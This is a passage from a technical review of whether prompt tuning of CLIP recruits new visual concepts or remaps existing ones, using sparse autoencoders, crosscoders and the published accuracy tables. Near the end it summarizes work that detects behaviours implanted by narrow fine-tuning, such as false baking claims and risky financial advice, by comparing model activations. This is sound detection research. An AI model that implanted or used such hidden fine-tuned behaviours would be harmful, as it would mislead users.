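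They also found that accuracy tended to rise more on datasets whose word profiles changed more, with a correlation of 0.64. They call this exploratory because there are only 11 datasets and EuroSAT is an extreme case. The same caution largely applies to the correlation of 0.63 between visual recruitment and the accuracy gain in points. EuroSAT and DTD change most in both studies, so these correlations cannot separate the effect of recruited visual concepts from that of altered class vectors.

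### How far the comparison reaches

Lim and colleagues compared concept activations before and after prompting only at layer 11. MaPLe's prompts enter at the first nine layers, where their effects on the activations may be larger or smaller than at layer 11. The last set of prompt tokens also stays in the sequence after layer 9. These tokens can still take attention from the image tokens and change the class token in layer 12, after PatchSAE has recorded its activations. Counts at several layers would show whether concepts change early and then return to their usual levels, or hardly change at any layer.

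All the counts also come from one prompt method, MaPLe, which may improve accuracy without changing visual concepts much, because its text prompts can correct many predictions by changing the class vectors. But visual prompts alone can produce most of the gain. Khattak and colleagues measured an average accuracy on base classes of 69.34% for CLIP, 80.24% for the variant with prompts only in the image encoder, and 82.28% for MaPLe. Running PatchSAE on that variant would be a harder test of the claim that the concepts stay the same. If the top latents still overlapped almost completely, the gain would have to come from small changes in their strengths or from how layer 12 processes them.

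MaPLe also adds far fewer prompt tokens than some versions of VPT, so those versions can push the activations in more directions. The comparison also covers only one model, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. CLIP's training data was so large and varied that the model probably already has concepts for most flowers, pets and dishes. A model trained on fewer or less varied images might need to recruit more concepts.

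Finally, the study does not compare prompting with another form of adaptation. Full fine-tuning might preserve as many of the top latents, so the apparently high overlap of 11.25 latents on Caltech101 may not be specific to prompts. Lim and colleagues chose prompt-based adaptation so that the same SAE could serve both models, and left full fine-tuning to later work.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives a reason to expect a difference, because it concludes from CKA scores for CLIP's vision encoder that fine-tuning completely changes the representations. But CKA does not measure which latents are active, and training weights does not always change activations more than prompting does. In the language model that Wang and colleagues tested, LoRA changed activations much less than a prefix did.

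Another useful baseline would be prompts that do not help with the task, such as prompts trained on Food101 and applied to EuroSAT. If they activated about as many new latents as EuroSAT's own prompts, recruitment would probably be a side effect of adding tokens to the sequence. If they activated almost none, it would be more plausible that training had recruited the latents EuroSAT's prompts activate because they help with satellite images.

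## How the same concepts come to give better predictions

If nearly the same latents fire for a class before and after prompting, the model may be using them differently. But a latent can fire often without affecting the prediction much, so Lim and colleagues tested whether the most active latents influence CLIP's predictions.

### Deleting latents from the model

Their test, top-k masking, removes some latents from CLIP's activations and measures how accurate the model remains. For each class, Lim and colleagues rank the latents by their class totals on the training images and take the top k. They then run CLIP on the test images with a change at layer 11:

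1. PatchSAE's encoder turns each token's activation into latent strengths.
2. A mask multiplies every strength by 1 or 0. It can keep only the top k latents, or delete those k and keep the rest.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the remaining strengths.
4. Layer 12 processes the rebuilt activations, and CLIP compares the resulting image vector with the class vectors.

On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy was 68.25% without PatchSAE, 64.82% with all latents kept and 0.1% with none kept. When the mask deletes every latent, the decoder gives the same output for every token of every image. CLIP then assigns every image the same label, which is correct for one of the 1,000 classes.

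Between these extremes, accuracy depended on which latents the mask removed. Deleting a class's own top latents lowered accuracy considerably, and keeping more of them raised it. Deleting random latents had little effect until the mask removed many of them.

The random deletions are a weak comparison because a token activates only about 149 of the 49,152 latents, so deleting 100 at random removes an average of 0.3 of a token's active latents. Lim and colleagues also deleted the latents that fire most across the whole dataset, which is a better comparison because these latents are often active. This too had little effect until they deleted many latents. These latents probably respond to features that many classes share, so deleting them does little to favour one class over another.

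The accuracy with only a few latents kept is harder to interpret, because the mask for a test image appears to depend on the image's true class, which leaks information about the answer. If only latents typical of roses can fire, the model is more likely to answer "rose" even when the photograph is unclear. The test therefore measures how strongly a class's typical latents lead the model to that class, rather than how well it could recognise the class from them without that information.

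### The same latents in two models

Lim and colleagues then repeated the test with both CLIP and MaPLe. They used one model's class totals to choose the latents, and classified the images with either the same model or the other one. They ran all four combinations on the base and novel classes of 11 datasets.

MaPLe consistently classified images better than CLIP with the same number of latents. Which model chose the latents made no significant difference. On ImageNet, Lim and colleagues also trained a second SAE on MaPLe's activations and got consistent results.

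The results are similar whichever model chooses the latents, but this adds little to the earlier comparison. The two models' top latents mostly overlap, so the masks are nearly the same. EuroSAT is a better test because the two lists differ more there. If the latents recruited on EuroSAT produced most of the gain, MaPLe's choice of latents should work noticeably better than CLIP's. Lim and colleagues do not report such an exception.

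For the king protea class, the latents' totals are almost perfectly correlated between CLIP and MaPLe, and the top latents seem to represent visual attributes relevant to the flower. With the same latents kept, MaPLe predicted the right class and CLIP did not. In some other examples, MaPLe was correct with only the top two latents, while CLIP was wrong with the same two.

Lim and colleagues describe a similar case from EuroSAT, but it is less clear because prompting recruited more latents on that dataset. They chose both cases because adaptation had greatly improved the predictions, so the cases show how a prompt can help but not how often it helps this way.

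### From shared latents to remapping

Lim and colleagues infer remapping from three findings: the top latents affect the predictions, both models activate nearly the same ones, and MaPLe predicts better from them.

However, the same latents can be active at different strengths. When MaPLe classifies an image, PatchSAE receives MaPLe's activations from layer 11, and the mask doesn't set the strengths of the latents it keeps to CLIP's values. In the invented example at the start of this report, a prompt corrected a prediction by raising one concept's strength from 2 to 3. Both concepts in that example were active before and after the change, so top-k masking could make this change in strength look like a new connection.

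A stricter test would be to pass CLIP's layer 11 activations through the rest of MaPLe. Any improvement would then have to come from remapping, because the concept activations would be the same as in CLIP.

Even this would not show where the remapping happens. Switching the classifying model from CLIP to MaPLe changes the class vectors, and MaPLe's remaining prompt tokens can also affect how layer 12 turns concepts into an image vector.

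Researchers could separate the effects of MaPLe's image vectors and class vectors by combining CLIP's image vectors with MaPLe's class vectors, and then doing the reverse. If the first combination kept most of MaPLe's gain, the class vectors would be enough to explain it. If both combinations did badly, the result would be harder to interpret, because MaPLe's text and image prompts may work only together.

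### Gains from text prompts alone

CoOp can only remap, so it gives clearer evidence that remapping can produce large gains. The following accuracies, in percent, come from Khattak and colleagues:

| Dataset | Base: CLIP | Base: CoOp | Base: MaPLe | Novel: CLIP | Novel: CoOp | Novel: MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.43 | 76.47 | 76.66 | 68.14 | 67.88 | 70.54 |
| Caltech101 | 96.84 | 98.00 | 97.74 | 94.00 | 89.81 | 94.36 |
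| OxfordPets | 91.17 | 93.67 | 95.43 | 97.26 | 95.29 | 97.76 |
| StanfordCars | 63.37 | 78.12 | 72.94 | 74.89 | 60.40 | 74.00 |
| Flowers102 | 72.08 | 97.60 | 95.92 | 77.80 | 59.67 | 72.46 |
| Food101 | 90.10 | 88.33 | 90.71 | 91.22 | 82.26 | 92.05 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 27.19 | 40.44 | 37.44 | 36.29 | 22.30 | 35.61 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 69.36 | 80.60 | 80.82 | 75.35 | 65.89 | 78.70 |
| DTD | 53.24 | 79.44 | 80.36 | 59.90 | 41.18 | 59.18 |
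| EuroSAT | 56.48 | 92.19 | 94.07 | 64.05 | 54.74 | 73.23 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 70.53 | 84.69 | 83.00 | 77.50 | 56.05 | 78.66 |
| Average | 69.34 | 82.69 | 82.28 | 74.22 | 63.22 | 75.14 |

On base classes, CoOp's average is slightly higher than MaPLe's. On Flowers102, CoOp gained 25.5 points without any change in the visual concepts.

MaPLe recruited the most latents on EuroSAT and DTD, yet CoOp did almost as well on both. CoOp gained 35.7 points on EuroSAT, compared with 37.6 for MaPLe, and 26.2 on DTD, compared with 27.1. CLIP's original image vectors therefore already contained most of the information needed to tell these classes apart. The recruited latents may still help MaPLe, but a gain of this size does not require them.

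### What the image prompts add

The difference between CoOp and MaPLe is only a rough estimate of what image prompts contribute. On base classes, it ranges from a 5.2-point advantage for CoOp on StanfordCars to a 2.4-point advantage for MaPLe on Food101. CoOp did worse than the original CLIP on Food101, so MaPLe's advantage there may only reflect CoOp's poor training.

The methods also differ in how long they train and how many layers have text prompts. Khattak and colleagues tested several variants that make the comparison fairer. These are the averages over the 11 datasets:

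| What the training changes | Base | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompts at the input, 200 epochs (CoOp) | 82.69 | 63.22 |
| Text prompts at the input, 10 epochs | 80.85 | 70.02 |
| Text prompts in 12 layers | 81.72 | 73.81 |
| Image prompts in 12 layers | 80.24 | 73.43 |
| Separate text and image prompts in 12 layers | 82.15 | 74.07 |
| Coupled text and image prompts in nine layers (MaPLe) | 82.28 | 75.14 |

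Shortening CoOp's training from 200 epochs (passes through the training images) to 10, with some other changes to the settings, raised its accuracy on novel classes by 6.8 points. This closed more than half of MaPLe's 11.9-point lead over CoOp on those classes without any image prompts.

On average, image prompts add little when the text prompts are already good. Text prompts in 12 layers produced 12.4 points of MaPLe's 12.9-point average gain on base classes. Adding separate image prompts raised accuracy by 0.4 points on base classes and 0.3 on novel classes. Coupling the image prompts to the text prompts, as MaPLe does, added another 0.1 points on base classes and 1.1 on novel classes.

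Since image prompts alone also produce most of the gain, the two kinds of prompt seem able to correct many of the same errors.

Some evidence suggests that image prompts change the image vectors in a useful way. Khattak and colleagues plotted image vectors in two dimensions for three datasets, and MaPLe's were more clearly separated by class than CLIP's. However, such plots can distort distances, and separation in the final image vectors could come from either activation changes or remapping in layer 12.

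On EuroSAT, MaPLe's class vectors were further apart than CoOp's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 compared with 0.83. Part of MaPLe's small advantage on this dataset may therefore come from the text side.

Image prompts may be more useful when the style of the images changes. Khattak and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet and tested them on four variants of the dataset:

| Test images | CLIP | CoOp | MaPLe |
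|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 60.83 | 64.20 | 64.07 |
| Sketches | 46.15 | 47.99 | 49.15 |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | 47.77 | 49.71 | 50.90 |
| Artistic renditions | 73.96 | 75.21 | 76.98 |

CoOp improved on CLIP in all four tests, so connections fitted to a set of classes can remain useful when the images look different. MaPLe did no better than CoOp on new photographs but scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher on the other variants. This is consistent with a modest benefit from MaPLe's image prompts, although its text prompts also differ from CoOp's.

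*Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) similarly argues that, for satellite images, prompting both encoders makes CLIP more robust to differences in resolution, atmospheric conditions and viewing geometry, and that prompting only one often works less well.

### Classes the prompts were not trained on

Testing the model on novel classes, which were held back from training, is another way to see what training changed. If prompts improved the model's perception of satellite images or cars in general, they should often help with novel classes too. Connections fitted only to the base classes might not help with novel classes at all.

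The published accuracies and those that Lim and colleagues measured lead to different conclusions for some datasets:

| Novel classes | CLIP, Lim | MaPLe, Lim | Change, Lim | Change, Khattak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StanfordCars | 66.46 | 60.63 | −5.83 | −0.89 |
| EuroSAT | 62.42 | 55.77 | −6.65 | +9.18 |
| Flowers102 | 69.26 | 68.41 | −0.85 | −5.34 |
| DTD | 53.44 | 55.62 | +2.18 | −0.72 |
| SUN397 | 72.27 | 76.26 | +3.99 | +3.35 |
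| Average of 11 datasets | 69.40 | 69.53 | +0.13 | +0.92 |

For EuroSAT, even the direction of the change differs between the two papers. MaPLe's novel accuracy was 73.23% in one and 55.77% in the other. Khattak and colleagues averaged three training runs, so a single run could give a different result, but a gap of more than 17 points seems too large to attribute to ordinary variation without checking.

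The averages agree much better. MaPLe improved accuracy on base classes by 12.9 points in the published results and by 12.5 in the new measurements, but it improved accuracy on novel classes by less than one point in both. Most of the benefit is therefore specific to the classes used in training. This favours remapping over a general improvement in perception, though a prompt could also recruit concepts that are useful only for the base classes.

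Remapping alone can reduce accuracy on novel classes, as it does in CoOp. CoOp was less accurate than CLIP on these classes in all 11 datasets, for example by 14.5 points on StanfordCars and 9.3 on EuroSAT. *Adapting Vision-Language Models to Open Classes via Test-Time Prompt Tuning* (2024) also reports an average drop of 11.8% and attributes it to overfitting on the few training images from the base classes.

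In an invented example, a satellite dataset has highways among its base classes, and rivers and residential areas among its novel classes. In an image of a river, the concept "long thin lines" has strength 3 and "water" has strength 1. Before training, the class weights for these concepts are (0.5, 0.6) for rivers and (0.4, 0.1) for residential areas. The river class scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.1 and the residential class scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3, so the prediction is correct.

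Training then adjusts the text prompt so that long lines count more towards highways. All classes share the prompt, so this can also change the weights for related class names. If the weight of long lines for residential areas rises from 0.4 to 0.7, that class gets the highest score, 2.2. The prediction is then wrong, even though the image and its concepts haven't changed.

This is a plausible explanation for MaPLe's drop on StanfordCars, because its top latents for novel classes hardly changed there, with an average high-to-low count of 0.12 and a low-to-high count of 0.16. On EuroSAT's novel classes, the counts were 1.00 and 2.30, so the drop there in the new measurements could come from changes in the visual concepts as well as from poor connections.

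Other results also suggest that prompts fit the base classes too closely. Khattak and colleagues found that longer prompts in MaPLe generally left base accuracy about the same but lowered novel accuracy. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, extending CoOp's context from four vectors to 60 reduced novel accuracy on ImageNet from 67.88% to 65.34%, while base accuracy fell only from 76.47% to 76.16%.

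That paper proposed a remedy called CoCoOp. A small trained network turns each image vector into an additional vector, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector in the text prompt. The class vectors therefore vary from image to image, but CoCoOp doesn't change the image vectors themselves. Its average accuracy on novel classes was 71.69%, 8.5 points higher than CoOp's, and the paper attributes this gain to prompts that adapt to each image.

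Two later results make this explanation doubtful. CoOp reached 70.02% when Khattak and colleagues trained it with CoCoOp's settings, so most of the improvement did not require information from the image. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that replacing the image information with fixed random noise gave better results on both base and novel classes. The improvement on novel classes may therefore come mostly from fitting the base classes less closely.

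### Label mapping in pixel prompting

Researchers studying pixel prompts had already needed to connect a frozen model's outputs to new classes. A model trained on ImageNet can output only ImageNet's labels. To use it for a flower dataset, a developer has to decide which of those labels will stand for each flower. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2022) calls this the label-mapping problem.

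The simplest mapping assigns the labels at random. A daisy might then correspond to "fire engine", and training would have to find a pixel pattern that makes the model output "fire engine" for images of daisies. A better mapping could use a label that the model already tends to give to daisies. The mapping comes after the frozen model, so changing it counts as remapping and doesn't affect the model's activations for a given input.

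Later work replaced the assignment of labels with a trained layer that connects every original label to every new class. For 1,000 original labels and 102 flower classes, this layer has 102,000 weights. It can combine evidence from many labels, so it works much like a linear classifier applied to the model's 1,000 outputs.

Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, compared a prompting system that uses this layer with the earlier method of Chen and colleagues. On Flowers102, the newer system raised the accuracy of an image model called VMamba from 38.9% to 93.67%. It can also resize the prompt, but in tests on a smaller version of VMamba, the trained mapping was the main source of the improvement. A poor connection to the new labels evidently caused much of the earlier method's low accuracy, rather than a weakness in pixel prompts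 or in the model's concepts.

The trained mapping can also overfit. On DTD, all six models that Hergenröther and Orvieto tested reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images, but only 62% to 71% on the test images. Penalising the squared weights of the mapping raised VMamba's test accuracy from 67.87% to 70.31%, while applying the same penalty to the prompt raised it only to 68.84%. Penalising the weights' absolute sizes instead helped about equally whether applied to the mapping or the prompt.

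Hergenröther and Orvieto also trained linear classifiers on the models' features without pixel prompts. On DTD, these classifiers did better than prompting for five of the six models, including the ViT, where they reached 71.38% accuracy against 62.13% for prompting. For most of the models, then, changing the input had no advantage over remapping on this dataset, unlike in the earlier test of CLIP on street-view house numbers.

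## How a new concept could escape the comparison

PatchSAE learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so it has no latent for a direction that the model began to use only with MaPLe's prompts. A new concept could therefore never appear in Lim and colleagues' comparison, and the class totals might look much the same whether or not prompting created one.

Despite this objection, CoOp's results still show that large gains do not require new visual concepts. It remains open whether prompts inside the image encoder create them anyway.

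### Where an unlisted direction would go

Suppose activations have three dimensions and the dictionary has two latents, fur along (1, 0, 0) and grass along (0, 1, 0). The encoder measures an activation's component along each direction. In the original model, one patch has the activation (3, 1, 0), which the SAE rebuilds perfectly. A prompt then adds a new signal of strength 2.

| Direction of the new signal | Activation with the prompt | Fur | Grass | Squared error |
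|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (4.2, 1, 1.6) | 4.2 | 1 | 2.56 |

When the signal points along (0, 0, 1), both latents keep their strengths and all of the signal ends up in the reconstruction error. Someone looking only at the latents would conclude that nothing had changed. When the signal points along (0.6, 0, 0.8), it overlaps with fur, so the fur latent rises from 3 to 4.2. This looks like an ordinary change in activation, but part of the signal is in the reconstruction error.

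PatchSAE has 64 times as many latents as dimensions, so a new direction would probably overlap a little with many of them. For example, a direction spread evenly across 100 latents at right angles to one another has a component of 0.1 along each. At a strength of 1.9, it would raise each latent by 0.19, so latents that started at zero would stay below the threshold of 0.2 and count as inactive. The encoder's offsets might also cut such small values to zero, which would move that part of the signal into the error.

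### Measuring what the dictionary misses

The most direct check is to compare PatchSAE's reconstruction error on the original and prompted models, separately for each dataset. The error should be relative to how much the activations vary, because prompts can also make activations larger:

relative error = average of ‖ẑ − z‖² / average of ‖z − z̄‖²

Here z̄ is the model's average activation on that dataset. Both models have to process the same images. PatchSAE was trained on ImageNet and may reconstruct satellite images poorly even without prompts, so only the increase in error from CLIP to MaPLe would suggest that the prompts added something. Lim and colleagues do not report this error for the prompted models.

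There is some evidence that a missing concept does raise the error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs of different sizes on the language model GPT-2. The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in the SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. They measured both SAEs' errors on text where the "make sure" latent was inactive and text where it was active:

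| Dictionary | Latent inactive | Latent active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents, one for "make sure" | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 (13%) |
| 768 latents, none for "make sure" | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 (22%) |

The error rose about twice as much in the dictionary without the latent as in the one with it. The pattern was similar on average for all 657 latents in the larger SAE that had no close match in the smaller one. But the error rose in both dictionaries, so an increase alone does not prove that a concept is missing.

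A concept can also be missing from an SAE without being new to the model. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and the sum counted it twice. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE had left out something that GPT-2 represented. The average error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152, and doubling the dictionary again reduced it further, to 1.14. PatchSAE also has 49,152 latents, so it may well lack some concepts that the original CLIP uses, especially ones that rarely matter for ImageNet's photographs. If a prompt made CLIP use such a concept for EuroSAT, the error would rise just as it would for a new concept.

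A constant offset in an unused direction carries no information about the image, but it would also raise the error. Researchers should therefore subtract each model's average activation first, then check whether the remaining error differs between classes.

The top-k masking test is a second way to measure what the dictionary misses, because it discards the reconstruction error before layer 12. MaPLe still classified images better than CLIP in this test, so at least part of its advantage does not depend on directions outside the dictionary. Researchers could estimate the size of that part by keeping all the latents and measuring how much accuracy each model loses. If MaPLe lost far more than CLIP on EuroSAT, the discarded error probably contained something useful for satellite images. This test would miss a new signal spread over old latents, because the reconstruction would preserve it.

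### The second dictionary

Lim and colleagues trained a second SAE, on CLIP with MaPLe's prompts for ImageNet, to check whether PatchSAE suits the prompted model. The masking test gave consistent results with every combination of the two SAEs and the two models.

This is a reasonable check, because an SAE trained on the prompted model can learn directions that only the prompted model uses. If those directions had mattered for classification, masking with the new SAE's latents might have produced different results.

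However, ImageNet is one of the least likely places to find a new concept. On its base classes, MaPLe raised accuracy only from 69.88% to 73.80%, and the average low-to-high count was 0.12. PatchSAE had also learned its latents from ImageNet images. The objection matters most for EuroSAT, whose images look least like ordinary photographs. Lim and colleagues do not report an SAE trained on the EuroSAT version of MaPLe.

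The masking test also compares accuracies, and two dictionaries can give similar accuracies with different latents. To look for new concepts, one would have to match each latent in the second dictionary to its closest counterpart in the first and examine those with no close match. Lim and colleagues plotted how often and how strongly the latents of each SAE fire, but do not report such a matching.

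### Why two dictionaries are hard to match

Unmatched latents would be hard to interpret, because they also appear when nothing about the model has changed. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on the same activations four times, changing only the random seed. They compared two dictionaries by looking for the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average cosine similarity. That average is the stability score, which is 1 if both dictionaries contain the same directions.

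For one common type of SAE on the vision model DINOv2, the score was only about 0.5, even after training on more than 250 million tokens. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect. In one pair of runs, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one dictionary had a similarity of only 0.58 to its counterpart in the other.

Fel and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, half the concepts in a dictionary survive a new training run and unrelated ones replace the other half. But the average similarity could also mean that most directions shift partway, because two latents with similarities of 1 and 0 have the same average as two with similarities of 0.5 each. In both cases, many latents in a second dictionary would seem new even if both SAEs described the same model. PatchSAE is a different type of SAE on a different model, so it could be more or less stable.

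Dictionaries can also cause trouble by dividing up concepts differently. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can describe a blue square with one latent for "blue" and one for "square". A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and describe the same image with one active latent. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's solution, even though "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

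Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rewrite each of the 49,152 directions in an SAE's dictionary as a sum of a few simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions related to science, famous people and Germany, among others. The meta-SAE used an average of four directions per latent and explained 55.47% of the variance. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

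An SAE trained on the prompted model might similarly have a latent for "green field from above" where PatchSAE has separate latents for "green", "field" and "aerial view". Before calling the combined latent new, researchers should check whether a few of PatchSAE's directions add up to it. The incomplete reconstruction in GPT-2 suggests this check would leave many cases undecided.

Fel and colleagues propose a more stable kind of dictionary. In an ordinary SAE, training can place a latent's direction anywhere in the activation space. An archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If the activations were (4, 0) and (0, 2), the dictionary could include their midpoint, (2, 1), but not (4, 2). With this restriction, dictionaries from separate training runs agree about as well as those learned by older methods. A relaxed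 version allows small departures from the averages and reconstructs activations as well as standard SAEs.

Archetypal dictionaries would make matching more trustworthy, but researchers would need to fit them to the prompted model as well as the original. Each entry in such a dictionary is a weighted average of activations, so if no activation in the original CLIP has a component along some direction, no entry built from those activations has one either. A dictionary built from the original model alone would therefore exclude new concepts even more strictly than PatchSAE does.

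### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning from both models at once. It is an SAE with a shared list of latents and two decoders, one for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works. Let z be the original model's activation for some input and z′ the adapted model's activation for the same input. The encoder combines both to compute one strength for each latent s:

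hₛ = max(0, eₛ · z + e′ₛ · z′ + cₛ)

Each decoder then rebuilds its own model's activation from the same strengths:

ẑ = b + Σₛ hₛ dₛ

ẑ′ = b′ + Σₛ hₛ d′ₛ

A latent therefore has two directions, dₛ for the original model and d′ₛ for the adapted one. If a concept matters only in the adapted model, dₛ has nothing to contribute to the reconstruction and its length should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

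relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖d′ₛ‖ − ‖dₛ‖) / max(‖d′ₛ‖, ‖dₛ‖))

A latent with lengths of 1.8 in the original model and 2 in the adapted one has a relative norm of ½ × (1 + 0.2 / 2) = 0.55. If the lengths are 0.1 and 2, the relative norm is 0.975. Minder and colleagues count latents from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, those from 0.9 to 1 as exclusive to the adapted model, and those from 0 to 0.1 as exclusive to the original.

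A direction that only the prompted model uses can thus get its own latent, which is impossible with a fixed dictionary. But a latent exclusive to the prompted model is not necessarily new, since Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish latents that adaptation created from existing ones that now fire on different inputs.

In the earlier example, prompting recruits an existing furrow concept for satellite images. A crosscoder trained only on satellite images would mark the concept as exclusive to the prompted model, because the original model doesn't use it on those images. Adding ordinary photographs to the training data would provide evidence that both models use the direction. Even then, the most accurate description would have two latents with the same direction, a shared one for photographs and an exclusive one for satellite images. Researchers would have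 to notice that the directions match to recognize that the exclusive latent isn't a new concept.

| What the prompt does | PatchSAE's fixed dictionary | Crosscoder trained on task images and varied photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits an old concept | The latent's class total rises | An exclusive latent, with a shared latent in the same direction |
| Creates a new concept | Higher error, or small changes in many latents | An exclusive latent with no such counterpart |
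| Remaps concepts after layer 11 | No change | No exclusive latent |

The table describes ideal cases. In practice, the way a crosscoder enforces sparsity can make shared concepts seem exclusive.

### Shared latents that look exclusive

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, as PatchSAE does. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the combined length of its two directions and adds up the results. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this penalty produces misleading latents.

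One possible error is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1, and the concept's true size is 3 in the adapted model and 1 in the original. The relative norm should be about 0.83, too low for the concept to count as exclusive to the adapted model. Suppose also that the loss for each model is the squared error plus 2 times the length of the direction. For the original model, the loss is 2 at a length of 1 but only 1 at a length of 0, which is the minimum. For the adapted model, the loss is lowest at a length of 2. The relative norm is then 1, so the concept appears exclusive to the adapted model, although a third as much of it was present in the original.

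Latent decoupling can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared latent, or with two exclusive latents that fire together, one for each model. The loss does not favour the shared latent, because both options give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty, which adds the lengths of the two models' directions either way. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of exclusive latents, with a cosine similarity of 1 between their directions.

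Latent scaling was developed to detect both problems. It finds the multiple β of a supposedly exclusive latent's contribution that best fits the original model's activations, then does the same for the adapted model. In a simplified case, β is the concept's size times the share of the latent's activations in which the concept is present. If the concept has size 2 and is present every time in the adapted model but only 5% of the time in the original, β is 2 for the adapted model and 0.1 for the original. Dividing the original's β by the adapted model's gives 0.05, so the latent is close to exclusive. A ratio near 1 would mean that the concept is equally present in both.

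Computing this ratio separately for the reconstruction error and the reconstruction distinguishes the two problems. Complete shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the original model's reconstruction error, while latent decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, under another latent. Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as specific to the adapted model if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

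They tested this on middle-layer activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, before and after its chatbot training. The L1 crosscoder gave 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test.

A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps a fixed number of latents active per batch of inputs instead of penalizing length. A small direction in the original model can therefore remain instead of being shrunk to zero, and a shared latent counts once toward the limit, while a decoupled pair would count twice. Most of the exclusive latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, including one that fires when a user states something false and several related to refusing requests.

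Minder and colleagues also checked whether the exclusive latents affected behaviour. They added latents' contributions to the original model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. For the first nine words or word pieces of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms removed 50% of the difference, while adding the other half removed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, adding latents with high relative norms removed no more of the difference than adding those with low ones.

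Even a good crosscoder missed much of what had changed. Over full responses, all its latents together removed 59% of the difference, but swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error removed slightly more. Directions outside the crosscoder's dictionary can therefore affect behaviour considerably, at least in a language model with retrained weights. This supports measuring PatchSAE's reconstruction error before concluding that prompts add nothing outside its dictionary.

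Latent scaling would not distinguish new concepts from recruited ones. The furrow latent's ratio would be near zero on satellite images in either case, because the original model does not activate the direction there. Determining whether the original model already used the direction requires testing it on other images.

### Finding small differences

BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors latents that improve both reconstructions when a batch has room for only a few. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it displaces an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1 in one model. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they got more exclusive latents, but more of these were decoupled, and the number that passed the test did not grow.

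The bias is likely to matter for prompts if they change activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tackle the same difficulty in language models after narrow fine-tuning, which can change behaviour considerably through small changes in activations. Their crosscoder reserves 80% of its dictionary for non-shared latents and limits separately how many of each kind can be active. It also has an extra loss term. With Δ = z′ − z for the difference between the two models' activations, the term is

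‖Δ − Σₛ hₛ (d′ₛ − dₛ)‖²

where the sum includes only the non-shared latents. Shared latents cannot reduce this part of the loss, so the non-shared ones have to account for the difference, even if it is too small to matter much for the ordinary reconstruction.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce a specific behaviour, such as making a false claim about baking or giving risky financial advice. They counted a method as successful on a model if at least one of the top latents fired on suitable text and changed the behaviour when strengthened or weakened. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier design with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders with two different settings on four each, although the paper's text lists five successes for one of the BatchTopK settings.

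The paper also reports a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect on behaviour, so the method found no false differences in this test. The paper uses a different formula for the relative norm, in which values near 1 indicate the original model. However, it describes taking the latents related to fine-tuning from the high end, so anyone reusing the method should check which end of the scale corresponds to the fine-tuned model.

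Some behaviours were already partly present in the models before fine-tuning. When asked directly, the original model correctly rejected the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. After Kassem and colleagues strengthened the relevant latent, the same model agreed with the claim. So the original model's later layers could already respond to a direction that the crosscoder associated with fine-tuning.

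The same test would be less informative for prompts because MaPLe's later image layers have the same weights as CLIP's. A direction that affects predictions in MaPLe will probably have some effect in CLIP too, even if no image activated it before prompting.

### The experiment that is still needed

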